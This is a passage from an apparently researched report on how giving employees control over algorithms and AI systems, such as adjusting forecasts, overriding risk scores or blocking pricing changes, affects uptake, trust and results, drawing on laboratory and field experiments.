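The effect of control seemed to depend on experience with AI. The researchers compared the 42 participants who already used AI for recruiting with 42 similar people who did not. Among the novices, process control raised felt responsibility by 1.61 points and outcome control raised it by 1.31. Among the AI users, the changes were −0.03 and 0.06. If control mainly reassures beginners, a firm could expect its effect to wear off as employees gain experience. But the groups were small, and the AI users gave high ratings whatever the system was like, which left less room for improvement.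 In the full sample, the effect of either kind of control on willingness to follow the system also did not differ significantly between users and novices.

Transparency had the largest effect on willingness to follow the system, although it had made little difference in the bike-hire experiment by Bohlen and colleagues. The HR professionals only read that a system would provide explanations, while the people forecasting bike rentals had to make sense of actual curves. People may find the promise of an explanation more attractive than the explanation itself. The same could be true of control, since nobody in the HR experiment had to exercise it.

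### Correcting errors can lower people's opinion of a system

In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) studied what happens when people have to correct a system, which is different from being able to correct it. In their first experiment, 107 people on Mechanical Turk checked three rounds of 30 images from what they believed was a face-detection system. The system was right 80 per cent of the time in every round. Some participants only marked each result as right or wrong. Others also had to fix the mistakes by deleting boxes around things that were not faces and drawing boxes around faces the system had missed.

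People who repaired the mistakes were more likely to think that the system had got worse over time. They also gave lower estimates of its accuracy, though that difference was borderline, and their trust did not differ significantly. According to the paper's abstract, however, giving feedback lowered both trust and perceived accuracy. That result comes from the team's 2020 experiment, where both fell whether or not the system improved. The new analysis reuses some of the 2020 data, so it is not an independent check. The likely cause in both cases is that people remember errors better when they have spent time fixing them.

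The other two experiments used a task with more room for opinion. First 144 online workers and then 94 computing students checked a program that sorted textbook passages into history and computer science. The program highlighted the five words that had most influenced each decision. One group gave the program no feedback, another corrected its decisions and rated the words, and a third also replaced the words with ones they considered more relevant. Neither kind of feedback significantly affected trust or estimates of accuracy. Every group thought the program was becoming more accurate, although it was not, whereas in the face experiment every group's estimates had fallen.

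Honeycutt and colleagues think the results differed because one task was more subjective. A box either contains a face or it doesn't, so correcting it is just fixing the machine's mistake. Which words best show that a passage is about history is partly a matter of opinion, and someone who changes them may feel that she is bringing the model closer to her own way of thinking. This is plausible, but the researchers did not vary subjectivity directly. The text program also gave a kind of explanation and the face detector did not, which could account for the difference. Even in the more subjective task, giving feedback did no harm but did not make people trust the program more.

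Sales forecasting can involve both kinds of task. When the planner changes next month's forecast, she is exercising judgement, because nobody yet knows the right answer. If her manager asks her to flag every wrong forecast from last month, she is correcting plain errors, and she may form a lower opinion of the system than its record justifies. The participants in the face experiment also had to give feedback, and self-determination theory gives little reason to expect people to enjoy control they are obliged to exercise.

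Users may also become more frustrated if a system doesn't seem to respond to their feedback than if they couldn't give any, according to Honeycutt and colleagues. They attribute this finding to Stumpf, Sullivan and colleagues (2008), in *Integrating Rich User Feedback into Intelligent User Interfaces*. In that experiment, 43 students had up to 40 minutes to train a program that sorted emails into folders. They could correct its choice of folder, add or delete keywords, and give a keyword more weight. Afterwards, 37 per cent complained that the program learned too little from them, and 28 per cent that it learned too much. One student said that a small change had sent most of the inbox to a single folder. Students who had found the task frustrating were more likely to make these complaints.

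But every student could give feedback, so the experiment cannot show that they would have been less frustrated without that option. Studies of human groups, also cited in the 2026 paper, support the claim better. In those studies, people lost trust in a decision-making process when somebody asked for their views and then ignored them.

The students seem to have wanted a visible effect in proportion to what they had asked for. That might help explain why a little control over the output does so well. If the planner changes the forecast from 4,000 to 4,050, she gets exactly 4,050 and sees it at once. A change to the model's inputs could alter the forecast by more, but she may not be able to trace the result to what she did. Some designers are trying to make such effects easier to see. The experimental interface in *Rethinking User Empowerment in AI Recommender System* includes a diary that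 shows users how their actions have changed its recommendations.

### Is limited control a placebo?

One could object that a two-point allowance gives people a feeling of control but barely changes the forecast, much as a disconnected thermostat may stop office workers complaining about the temperature. This could harm the planner. If control makes employees feel responsible, as it did in the HR experiment, she could feel responsible for forecasts she had almost no power to change, and her manager might hold her responsible for them too.

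A fake thermostat satisfies people only until they find out it is fake, but people in the forecasting experiments knew how little control they would have before they chose whether to use the algorithm. Joseph Simmons, who co-wrote the 2018 paper, describes a typical case in Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Cade Massey and Joseph Simmons discuss how to overcome 'algorithm aversion'*. An algorithm predicts that a student will have a grade average of 3.2, and the user doesn't want to just accept the number. When she is told that she can adjust it by 0.1, she is happy to use the algorithm. Such users may still overestimate what this small amount of control is worth.

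Limited adjustment can also improve results, because it gets more people to use the model, as Dietvorst and his co-authors found. This argument is good where people are free to ignore the system, but much weaker where they must use it. If the garden-tool company makes its forecasts compulsory and then lets planners change them by 2 per cent, the planners may be more contented, but the company has little reason to expect better forecasts.

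The face-detection experiment included a real placebo, a control that does nothing but that people believe works. Honeycutt and colleagues told some participants that the system would learn from their feedback between rounds, and made them wait 45 seconds each time while it supposedly updated, but it never changed. On average, these participants leaned towards believing that the system was using their feedback correctly (4.71 on a seven-point scale). Yet they trusted it no more, and thought it no more accurate, than participants who had been told that their answers would go to researchers for quality control. The researchers did not ask whether people would choose to use the system, so a fake control might still increase uptake. A firm could test whether its own limited control is a placebo by showing its planners how much their past adjustments had improved or worsened the forecasts, and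 then asking whether they still want to make them.

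## Do field experiments in firms show the same effect?

Field experiments in firms provide some support for user control, but less than laboratory experiments do. Employees of a Japanese vending machine business were slightly more willing to follow an algorithm that took account of their own forecasts. But salespeople at a Chinese education company used an algorithm more after their employer had required them to use it for three weeks. None of the field experiments repeats the laboratory comparison between an output that people can adjust and one that they must accept or reject as it is. Employees can often depart from a system's advice already, because they carry it out themselves, so these experiments mostly change something else.

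### Vending machines in Tokyo

Kawaguchi (2019), in *When Will Workers Follow an Algorithm?*, worked with a company that runs drinks vending machines in the Tokyo area. Choosing products for each machine takes a lot of trial and error, since nobody knows how a new iced tea will sell outside a particular station until a machine there has stocked it for a while. Kawaguchi developed an algorithm to take over this experimenting. Each week it chose the products for every machine in an area, then updated its estimates from that week's sales. It increased revenue in simulations.

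In the field, workers received the algorithm's choices as advice they could ignore. For some of the advice, Kawaguchi first asked workers to predict how new products would sell and used their predictions as the algorithm's starting values. This gave workers a form of process control in addition to their freedom to refuse the advice. Their influence would have been greatest in the first weeks, before the sales data began to outweigh their predictions.

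On average the workers did not follow the advice, although they had an incentive to increase sales. The experiment therefore failed to raise revenue, according to a summary from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2023). Including the workers' forecasts made them only slightly more willing to follow the algorithm, according to the same summary. In most of the laboratory experiments, by contrast, letting people adjust a forecast raised uptake by more than 20 percentage points.

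Even a slight increase in how often workers follow an algorithm may overstate the change in their attitude toward it. An algorithm that starts from a worker's own predictions will tend to recommend products she already favours, so she may follow it more often without thinking any better of it.

The workers themselves said they ignored the advice mainly because of the extra work, HKUST reports in another account of the experiment. This is believable, because somebody has to take out one drink and load another every time the algorithm recommends a new one. Giving workers more control would not remove this reason. But workload can't be the whole explanation, because asking workers for forecasts gave them slightly more to do, and some of them then followed the algorithm more.

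High-performing workers were more likely than others to ignore the plain advice, but also more likely to follow the version that used their forecasts. Workers to whom the company delegated more decisions also followed the plain advice less, and including their forecasts had more effect on them. Kawaguchi did not assign these differences between workers at random, so the comparisons are less secure than the main result. If they hold up, having a say in the inputs matters most to people who are good at the job and used to deciding for themselves, as the planner at the garden-tool company probably is.

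When workers did adopt the algorithm, they kept it away from their busiest machines. They may have been protecting their best sales from an algorithm they didn't trust, but as a result they never saw how it performed where the most money was at stake.

Employees may also ignore an algorithm for reasons that have little to do with control. *Algorithm Aversion: Evidence from Ridesharing Drivers* studied a system that advised drivers where to go. Drivers were less likely to follow it when it contradicted their own experience of that place and time, or when other drivers were doing something else. Some of this caution may have been sensible, because an algorithm that serves the whole platform can send an individual driver to a worse spot.

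Employees may also worry about how using AI makes them look. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) reports an experiment with 450 freelancers whom the author hired through Upwork to categorise images. An HR specialist would invite 30 per cent of them back at double the pay, and the experiment varied what the specialist could see about each worker, including how often the worker had changed an answer to match the AI's. Concern for their image can deter such workers from relying on AI, and an edit button would not remove that concern.

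### Three weeks without a choice

The strongest evidence against the case for control comes from a large online education company in China. Its salespeople had to book a teacher for each prospective pupil's trial lesson. They could choose from a list of available teachers or press a button to let an algorithm make the booking. The algorithm was designed to maximise the chance that the family would buy a course. Salespeople used it for only about a fifth of their bookings, and often for leads that were unlikely to buy anyway.

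The company then divided 171 salespeople into three groups for three weeks from the end of May 2019, Cao, Hu and colleagues report in *How Forced Intervention Facilitates AI Adoption*. One group of 59 could book only through the algorithm and no longer saw the list of teachers. Another 53 could book only by hand, and the remaining 59 could still choose between the two. Cao says in CUHK Business School's *Can force adoption solve AI resistance?* that the researchers only wanted a fair test of the algorithm and had not expected the three weeks to change anyone's behaviour afterwards.

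Forced use raised the share of bookings made with the algorithm by 15.8 percentage points over the following month, when everyone could choose again. The share had started at about 21 per cent, so the salespeople who had been forced to use it still booked most of their trial lessons by hand. Colleagues who had been free to choose throughout used the algorithm about as much as before.

Cao and colleagues attribute the result to how salespeople had been using the algorithm. An invented example shows how that use could mislead them. A salesperson has 100 leads, half good and half poor. Good leads buy 20 per cent of the time and poor leads 10 per cent, whether she or the algorithm picks the teacher. She distrusts the algorithm, so she gives it only 20 leads, 16 of them poor. The algorithm's bookings will then lead to a purchase 12 per cent of the time and her own nearly 16 per cent, although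 the algorithm is as good as she is. If she doesn't allow for the difference in leads, her distrust will seem justified, and she will keep giving it the poor ones.

Now the company makes her use the algorithm for every lead. Of her 100 leads, 15 buy, the same number as before, with less effort on her part. She has seen the algorithm handle good leads as well as poor ones and has lost nothing. When she can choose again, she should use it more, especially for good leads.

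The salespeople's later behaviour fits this account. Those who had been forced to use the algorithm gave it more of their good leads afterwards. Within this group, the people whose sales had improved most during the three weeks also increased their use most, a link that did not appear among colleagues who had been free to choose. Cao argues that habit alone would have led everyone in the forced group to carry on in much the same way.

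There is weaker evidence that bad results had been driving use down before the experiment. Imperial College London's *Why business leaders should force employees to use AI*, by Cao's co-author Jiankun Sun, describes a vicious cycle in which selective use makes the algorithm look poor, which reinforces distrust. But in the months before the experiment, salespeople's use of the algorithm did not depend on how well its earlier bookings had done. They may have learned nothing from those bookings, rather than wrongly concluding that the algorithm was poor.

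Some of the forced salespeople may also have credited the algorithm with what was simply a good month for the company. The share of leads that bought a course rose by about 1.6 percentage points in their group during the experiment, but it rose by almost exactly as much among the salespeople who could choose. Their view of the algorithm would still have become more accurate, because it was about as good as they were.

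Forcing salespeople to use the algorithm increased uptake and saved effort, but it had no detectable effect on the share of leads that bought a course or on the salespeople's results in the following month. It also did not lead to more resignations. At the end, 48 of the 59 people forced to use the algorithm were still at the company, compared with 47 of the 59 who could choose.

### Does forced use count against control?

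The experiment is evidence against the idea that people will eventually adopt a useful system if their employer leaves the choice to them. The salespeople had that choice for months and mostly booked by hand. The experiment is also evidence against the assumption that compulsion must cause lasting resentment. Self-determination theory suggests that people who lose a choice will resist to some extent, yet the salespeople used the algorithm more once they were again free to refuse it.

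But the researchers did not test the remedy that worked in the laboratory, which was letting people adjust the algorithm's output. Much like the laboratory participants with a fixed model, the salespeople could take the algorithm's choice or make their own. They could not pick from three suggested teachers or change a booking while keeping the rest of the algorithm's work. The right to adjust might have raised use by just as much, or by more. In the 2018 experiments, most people who had to accept the fixed model also kept using it in some form once they could choose, so requiring use at first and allowing adjustments later seem compatible.

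The company took away people's choice of whether to use the algorithm and gave it back three weeks later. The main finding is about what people did once they had that choice again, so it can't show that a permanent mandate would work as well. If a short mandate gives people the experience they need to judge a system, it could even make their later control more valuable.

People in a forced trial also learn only how well the system actually performs. If the algorithm had been worse than the salespeople, a fair trial should have discouraged them from using it, and the company would have lost sales during the trial. The algorithm was about as good as the salespeople, yet some of them used it less afterwards. In the forced group, individual changes in use ranged from a fall of 42 percentage points to a rise of 85.

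The conditions were also unusually good for learning. Each salesperson handled several leads a day and could find out within weeks which leads had bought a course. The planner forecasts only once a month, so she would have far less evidence after three weeks. She might need most of a year to learn as much, and if a large customer went bankrupt in that time, a locked forecast could do a lot of damage. In a safer trial, she would record her own forecasts alongside the system's and compare them later, without sending either untested set straight to the factory. She would get much of the same information, though Cao's experiment does not show that watching a system changes people's minds as much as having to work with it.

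Workload may also explain why a forced trial could succeed in one firm and fail in another. The education company's algorithm saved its salespeople from having to find a teacher, and three weeks was long enough for them to notice. The workers in Tokyo complained that the algorithm made more work for them, and three weeks of being forced to follow it would probably have confirmed their complaint.

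### Mandates and targets

In 2025 a large medical-device company in China used a much cruder form of compulsion to get employees to use its AI assistant, which searched the company's technical documents, customer records and regulatory files. Only 14.8 per cent of the intended users tried the assistant in its first month. The company then ordered about 5,000 of them to send it at least 200 queries a month. Those who missed the target once received a warning, and those who missed it repeatedly could lose about 2 per cent of a month's pay. *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) analysed the text and timing of every query.

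The share of employees who had ever used the assistant rose to 46 per cent after one month and 59 per cent after three. The order applied everywhere at once, so there is no comparison group, but such a sudden rise is hard to explain without it. After three months, about two in five employees had still not sent a query, despite the threat of a fine.

Many of those who did use the assistant were filling a quota. Among active users, 12 per cent sent exactly 200 queries in a month, and 95 per cent sent no more than 220. Use rose sharply towards the end of the month. Gong and colleagues classified 31 per cent of the queries as duplicate, personal or off-task, so the monthly totals overstated how much employees used the assistant for their work.

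After complaints that 200 queries took too much time, headquarters halved the target. Some branches passed the change on to their staff at once, others months later, and 15 were still enforcing the old target at the end of the year. Gong's team could therefore compare employees under the two targets in the same month. The lower target cut queries by an average of 29 per employee per month, and repeated or off-task queries made up about 90 per cent of the fall. The number of useful queries hardly changed. Monthly sales rose by 7 per cent among the roughly 500 salespeople whose individual results the company recorded. The data can't show whether they sold more because they wasted less time meeting the target or because they used the assistant better.

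Even employees who had tried the assistant before it was required sent fewer pointless queries under the lower target. The original requirement had apparently led willing users to pad their numbers too.

The education company avoided this problem because its salespeople had to use the algorithm for work they were doing anyway. The bookings were real, and each could lead to a real sale. At the medical-device company, an employee could meet the target by asking the same question twice, without learning whether the assistant was any good. No branch dropped the mandate, so we can't tell from the study how many people would have kept using the assistant by choice.

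A firm can also set a target for output and leave the use of AI to its employees. In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity, measured in merged pull requests (code changes the company has accepted), within twelve months. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at the company. Output per developer hardly changed when the order came, and doubled only in the tenth month. A developer's output rose by about 12 per cent when she started using AI and kept rising as she used it more.

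This is weak evidence for or against mandates. He and colleagues do not estimate a separate effect of the order, because it applied to every developer from the same day. They think it prompted many developers to start using AI, but the company introduced a new coding tool at about the same time, which could have had the same effect. The order also let developers decide when to start and how much to use the tools, and 113 of the 564 in the main analysis never started. The study does show that an announcement achieves little until people have spent hours using the tools.

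The target also affected reviewers, who each had to check about twice as many changes. The share of changes that a human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and automated reviews filled the gap. Reviewers formally kept the power to reject a colleague's work but had much less time to use it.

### Authority as part of a package

Krakowski, Haftor and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, come closest to testing the effect of how much authority employees have when they work with AI. They ran a field experiment with salespeople at a multinational pharmaceutical company and classified them by cognitive style as adaptors or innovators. Adaptors generally prefer to improve things within an agreed structure, while innovators prefer to change the structure. The researchers then fitted work procedures, decision-making authority, training and incentives to each style.

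One group received the AI system with this tailoring, another received it without, and a control group worked as usual. The group with tailoring sold 16 per cent more on average and booked 40 per cent more meetings with doctors and other decision-makers, according to the Stockholm School of Economics' *AI that fits your personality boosts sales meetings by 40 percent*. In the group without tailoring, sales and meetings both fell by 20 per cent, so the group with tailoring sold about 45 per cent more than the group without.

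The experiment changed authority along with three other things, so it can't show how much of the difference, if any, came from authority. Better training, or incentives that suited people better, could have produced most of the gain. The result is consistent with Spreitzer's conclusion that empowering practices work best in combination, but it doesn't prove that giving salespeople more authority over AI increases sales.

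It is not clear that more authority was the aim, since tailoring authority would be pointless if everyone did best with as much of it as possible. The researchers, not the salespeople, also set these arrangements, using a psychological profile. A planner who likes clear rules might work better with a forecasting system that has exact rules for when she may override it, while a colleague might find the same rules unbearable.

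Salespeople given the untailored AI did worse than those with no AI. Krakowski and colleagues attribute this to role conflicts and ambiguities, based on qualitative evidence. Login records show that tailoring also changed how people used the system, and this change accounts for part of the gain in sales. How the firm introduced the AI mattered more than whether it did, and getting more salespeople to use the untailored version might well have made things worse.

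### When somebody else has the final say

An employee's control over an AI can also affect other people. Bank customers, for example, may be more willing to take an AI's advice if they know a banker could have changed it. Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, tested this at two branches of a large German savings bank.

The researchers first trained a model on about a million past personal loans to predict which borrowers would default. Then 27 bankers assessed a selection of loans, saw the model's estimate of the risk, and gave their final recommendation on whether to invest. The bankers were free to disagree with the model, and their final recommendations matched its recommendations only 70 per cent of the time, but were not significantly more or less accurate than the model's.

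In the second stage, 130 customers decided whether to invest €100 in each of ten loans. At least one customer in ten would receive the real outcome of one of their decisions. Everyone decided once without advice and once with it. One group heard that the advice came from an AI, and a second heard that it came from a banker who had worked with an AI. A third group received the same advice as the second but heard only about the banker.

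For four of the ten loans, the AI alone and the banker with the AI gave identical advice. Customers followed it 79 per cent of the time when they thought a banker had been involved and 68 per cent of the time when they thought it came from the AI alone. Across all ten loans, after adjusting for differences in the advice and the customers, Yang and colleagues estimated that a banker's involvement made customers 15.5 percentage points more likely to follow the advice. The effect was concentrated in the riskier loans. For the safer ones, the estimate was smaller and could easily be due to chance.

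The customers had the final say over their own money in every group, so the difference can't come from having more control. They also don't seem to have believed that a banker and an AI make a better team, because they followed the advice just as readily when they heard only about the banker. In a follow-up experiment, Yang's team gave 100 people identical advice online and told all of them that it was right about 70 per cent of the time. The results suggested that the difference came from emotional trust, roughly how comfortable people feel relying on an adviser, and gave no sign that they expected the advice to be more accurate. The team measured emotional trust with only two questions, so this explanation is less certain than the effect itself.

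Customers gained from following the advice in this case. Those who knew that a banker had worked with the AI ended up with about 45 per cent more from their investments than those who had advice from the AI alone. Yang and colleagues warn that the same trust could cost customers money if the AI were unreliable.

A similar effect may occur inside firms, where the people who act on a forecast are often not the people who make it. The factory manager at the garden-tool company might accept the system's figures more readily if he knew that the planner could overrule them. But the bank's customers were reassured even when the banker's advice was identical to the AI's, and they could not tell how carefully she had checked it. The factory manager could be just as reassured by a planner who approves forecasts without reading them.

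## Does user control make the results better or worse?

User control can improve results by getting people to use a good system they would otherwise ignore, but it can also let them make the system's output worse. Which effect is larger depends on how many people would refuse to use a system whose output they couldn't change, and on whether those who do change it know anything the system doesn't. People with no extra information usually make the output slightly worse, but some who had it, such as child-protection workers, did better than the system alone.

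### The trade-off as a formula

Suppose a share u₀ of people use a system when they can't change its output, and a share u₁ use it when they can. Let eₕ be the average error of people working unaided, eₘ the average error of the untouched system, and eₐ the average error of the output after people have adjusted it. Counting both users and refusers, the average error is:

without control: u₀eₘ + (1 − u₀)eₕ

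with control: u₁eₐ + (1 − u₁)eₕ

Control therefore lowers the average error when:

u₁(eₕ − eₐ) > u₀(eₕ − eₘ)

Each side is the share of people who use the system, multiplied by how much better they do with it than alone.

In the 2018 experiments on forecasting test scores, about 47 per cent of people used a locked model and about 70 per cent used an adjustable one. The average error was 24.5 percentiles for people working alone, 18.2 for the model, 17.9 after limited adjustment and 20.25 after free adjustment.

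| Arrangement | Calculation | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Locked model, use is voluntary | 0.47 × 18.2 + 0.53 × 24.5 | 21.5 |
| Limited adjustment, use is voluntary | 0.70 × 17.9 + 0.30 × 24.5 | 19.9 |
| Free adjustment, use is voluntary | 0.70 × 20.25 + 0.30 × 24.5 | 21.5 |
| Locked model, use is compulsory | 1.00 × 18.2 | 18.2 |

Letting people make limited adjustments to the model gives better results than locking it, because more people use it and their changes do no harm. When people can adjust the model freely, the harm from their changes cancels out the gain from more people using it. Making everyone use the model gives the best results, because nobody relies on unaided guesses.

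This calculation is only an illustration. The uptake figures come from one experiment and the errors from another. In the second experiment people chose their own methods, so the errors may partly reflect which people chose which method. The calculation also assumes that as many people would use the model with free adjustment as with limited adjustment, and that those who refuse it forecast equally badly under every arrangement.

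The condition is easier to interpret if h stands for the average harm people do by adjusting, which is eₐ − eₘ:

(u₁ − u₀)(eₕ − eₘ) > u₁h

The left side is the gain from additional users, and the right side is the loss from adjustments by all users, including those who would have accepted the locked system anyway. With the figures above, people's changes could add about 2.1 percentiles of error before cancelling the gain. If 90 per cent of people already used the locked model and the rest would use it if given control, the limit would be about 0.6 percentiles. If everyone had to use the model, control would lower the error only if people's changes improved the forecasts.

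Whether the garden-tool company should let its planners edit the forecasts therefore depends partly on whether they use the system now. If most of them ignore it, the company can tolerate some bad edits, but if they already use it, the edits have to be good.

### When people know no more than the system

In Sele and Chugunova's Swiss experiment, people were slightly more likely to choose an algorithm over another person when they could adjust the output. The experiment also isolates the harm from adjusting. The recommendations from the algorithm and the person never differed by more than two percentiles, so the choice of source hardly affected accuracy. Any difference in accuracy between the groups had to come from participants' adjustments.

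Participants who could change the recommendations made slightly less accurate predictions than those who had to accept them. The 184 who could make changes were off by 18.0 percentiles on average, compared with 17.4 for the 108 who could not (p = 0.04). Yet those who could make changes were more confident in their predictions, with an average rating of 48 out of 100 compared with 41.

Participants also did not focus their changes on the recommendations that most needed them. They changed 60 per cent of the least accurate quarter, which were off by at least 26 percentiles, and 64 per cent of the others. When they changed one of the least accurate recommendations, they moved it by less (9.6 percentiles, compared with 11.3). Sele and Chugunova conclude that human monitors failed to act as an "emergency brake".

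This was a hard test for the monitors, however, because they saw the same nine facts about each student as the model did. Its recommendations were badly wrong when a student had scored much better or worse than expected from those facts. The monitors couldn't have identified these students from what was on the screen, and they received no feedback to learn from. The result is therefore good evidence that people can't check a system's quality without information of their own, but poor evidence that they overlook errors they could have seen.

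Automation bias concerns errors that people could have caught. The Swiss experiment found a possible sign of this bias, as people who changed a recommendation moved it by about 0.9 percentiles less when it came from the algorithm than when it came from a person. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) found that incorrect support from what people believed was an AI system affected their judgements of defendants in simulated criminal cases.

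Some large errors are obvious even to people with no special information. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca's *Believing in Analytics* mentions pricing software that listed a textbook at $23 million, and another failure that priced thousands of products at £0.01 and cost many small vendors up to £100,000 each. Average error is a poor guide to the value of having people catch such mistakes. A planner who makes a hundred forecasts slightly worse but stops one mistaken order for a million rakes may still save her company money.

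### When people can see what the system missed

In 2016 Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced a risk score for calls about possible child abuse or neglect. Call workers decide which families the county should investigate. The tool used administrative records to calculate a score from 1 to 20, and labelled some high-risk cases as mandatory. Workers needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate those cases. It later emerged that a technical fault had fed the tool incorrect data, often zeros in place of a family's real history, so some of the scores were wrong.

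De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, 2020) calculated what the scores should have been for 11,802 referrals and compared them with the workers' decisions. Workers investigated 66 per cent of all cases labelled mandatory, but only 57 per cent of those labelled that way by mistake.

Workers were better at noticing when a score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those that should have scored higher and about 30 per cent of the rest. The results of those investigations support their judgement. Social workers accepted more than half of the underestimated cases for services, compared with 15 per cent of the others in that range.

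The workers avoided many of what research on automation bias calls errors of omission, or failing to act because the system has raised no alarm. They were less consistent in avoiding errors of commission, or acting on a false alarm. Except among the highest scores, they showed no clear sign of recognising when a score was too high. They also investigated most of the cases wrongly labelled mandatory, though some of those families may have needed investigating, since a score just below the threshold is still high.

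De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons why the overrides worked. The workers had the details of the call, which the tool did not use. They could look up the family's records themselves, and those records were correct even when the tool's inputs were not. They had also learned to interpret such records before the tool existed, and workers who joined later might not do as well. The tool displayed only a score, not the data behind it. Showing the data might have exposed the fault or persuaded workers that they didn't need to check the original records.

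The comparison is weaker evidence than an experiment because the faulty scores were not assigned at random. The fault was also unusually easy for people to correct, because the missing information was in a database they already used. The Swiss participants had no comparable source to consult.

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), a later randomised trial, measured what happened to the children. At a US child-protection agency, teams of about five social workers decide each morning which reports to investigate. For a random selection of reported families, the teams could consult a score that predicted a child's risk of removal to foster care (N = 4,681). They consulted it in at least 73 per cent of these decisions and remained free to ignore it.

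Hospital admissions for injuries were 21 per cent lower among the children whose cases came with a score, although the agency investigated no more families overall and no more of the children with high scores. The teams' notes suggest that the score saved them some of the work of piecing together a family's history, and that they paid more attention to things it did not cover, such as recent changes at home. The teams also had to decide which children an investigation would help, whereas the algorithm predicted only which children were at high risk.

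Grimon and Mills estimate that teams with the score did better than the score would have done alone, and that the score and the teams' judgement each offset some of the other's unfairness. Teams with the score investigated fewer low-risk Black children, a group that workers without it investigated at unusually high rates. That finding is less certain because Black children made up only 4 per cent of the sample. The teams' judgement guarded against the extra investigations of Hispanic and low-income families that the score alone would have caused. The comparison with the score alone is also an estimate, because the law and practical constraints ruled out a group with no human judgement. The trial directly tested only the effect of giving a score to people who already had full discretion.

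*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo) also found benefits in Northampton County from giving supervisors a score while leaving the decision to them. In a randomised evaluation of 4,752 child referrals, access to the score reduced later reports of maltreatment. Here, though, the supervisors did respond to high scores, with more services and more foster-care placements for the children at highest predicted risk. Outcomes improved in both places, although staff followed the scores much more closely in one than in the other. The rate of overrides is therefore a poor measure of whether people are using a system well.

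### Managers who know their staff

Managers may also know things about their employees that are not in any database. Peru's environmental enforcement agency tested how useful this knowledge was in 2023, when it had a backlog of cases against companies suspected of breaking environmental rules. *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) covers 1,405 of these cases. Managers chose the cases for 39 legal analysts, and an algorithm chose them for another 56. Analysts in both groups had no choice of cases, so the study tested only the managers' control.

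By the end of the year, analysts had completed 44 per cent of the cases assigned by managers and 38 per cent of those assigned by the algorithm. After adjusting for differences between cases and between analysts, Ferreira and Cermeño León estimate that assignment by the algorithm reduced the share of cases completed on time by 5 percentage points. The evidence is moderate, with a p-value of 0.07 in a check that reshuffled the analysts between the groups 1,000 times. They found no effect on the size of fines or the outcome of appeals, so analysts who got their cases from managers do not seem to have worked faster by being less careful.

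The algorithm probably did worse because managers gave complex cases to experienced analysts. With other characteristics held constant, experienced analysts' cases were 15 percentage points more likely than other analysts' to be complex when a manager assigned them, but only 3 points more likely when the algorithm did. Most of the algorithm's disadvantage also came from complex cases.

The algorithm was at a disadvantage in this comparison. Its designers wanted it to even out workloads as well as get cases finished. When the agency ran it in June, 34 of the analysts had not yet been hired, so it filled their lists before anyone knew who they would be. An algorithm with data on each analyst's experience might have made many of the same matches as the managers. The managers may also have done better than usual because the experiment left them with fewer analysts to think about. Ferreira and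 Cermeño León did not test a compromise in which the algorithm proposes the lists and managers can change them.

They did test a milder use of the same software. For a random selection of cases, it displayed suggested completion dates, which analysts could ignore. The dates raised timely completion by about 4 percentage points. The benefit seemed to come mainly from cases that managers had assigned, although the difference between these and other cases could be due to chance.

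### Overrides in retail

Retail offers a more direct test, because a company can block some overrides and measure the effect on its profits. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports an experiment at a retailer of replacement car parts, where merchants' overrides of a data-driven tool reduced profitability by 5.77 per cent. The overrides increased profits for products in the growth stage, whose sales were still taking off, but reduced them for mature and declining products. New products have a shorter sales history for the tool to learn from, so the merchants probably had more to add.

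Zalando, a large European online fashion retailer, ran two experiments on the same question. Its algorithm sets a price for every product in each country. Category managers, who each specialize in an area such as men's outdoor sportswear, can then reduce the price. They may know about a trend that is not yet in the sales data, but they set the same discount in every country, even where demand differs. For *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*, Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024) arranged for the company to block some of these changes without telling the managers.

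The company began cautiously, including only the proposed discounts that it expected to do badly. It ranked the discounts by comparing the profit margin its software predicted at the manager's price with the margin at the algorithm's price, and chose the worse half. Over 15 days, blocking these discounts raised profit on the products by 237 per cent. The increase was so large partly because the managers' prices were producing very little profit, and apparently losses on some products.

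The other experiment covered 650,000 products in eight countries and blocked every discount in the treatment group. On the products that managers had wanted to discount, revenue fell by 38 per cent and profit did not change significantly overall. Blocking the better-ranked half of the managers' overrides reduced profit, while blocking the worse half seemed to increase it, though that increase was not significant on its own.

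The managers were thus right in some cases and wrong in others, and the company could partly predict which of their changes would pay off. Neither experiment lasted much more than two weeks, which is too short to show every benefit of a discount, such as clearing a warehouse before a style goes out of fashion.

Overrides can also be bad for the firm and good for its customers. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025) had 300 people play rival firms selling the same product. Simulated customers bought from whichever firm was cheaper and would pay at most 4. If both firms charged 4, each earned 120 per round. A firm that cut its price to 3 could earn 180 once, but if its rival used the pricing algorithm on offer, the algorithm would respond by dropping the rival's price to 1. When both firms used the algorithm, prices stayed at 4.

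As in other experiments, more people adopted the algorithm when they could override it. But participants kept overriding its prices or undercutting rivals who used it, and fewer people adopted it as the experiment went on. By the last of the five games, prices were lower in both groups that had access to the algorithm than in the group that never had it. Human control had made the results worse for the firms, though a competition authority would probably have preferred the lower prices.

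### What changes as AI gets stronger

Older evidence suggests that human control becomes harder to justify on accuracy alone as AI systems improve. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. In more than 95 per cent of the human-AI systems covered, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's contribution, so the results largely show what happens when people keep control of the decision.

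People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64, where g, like d, expresses differences in standard deviations). But they did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

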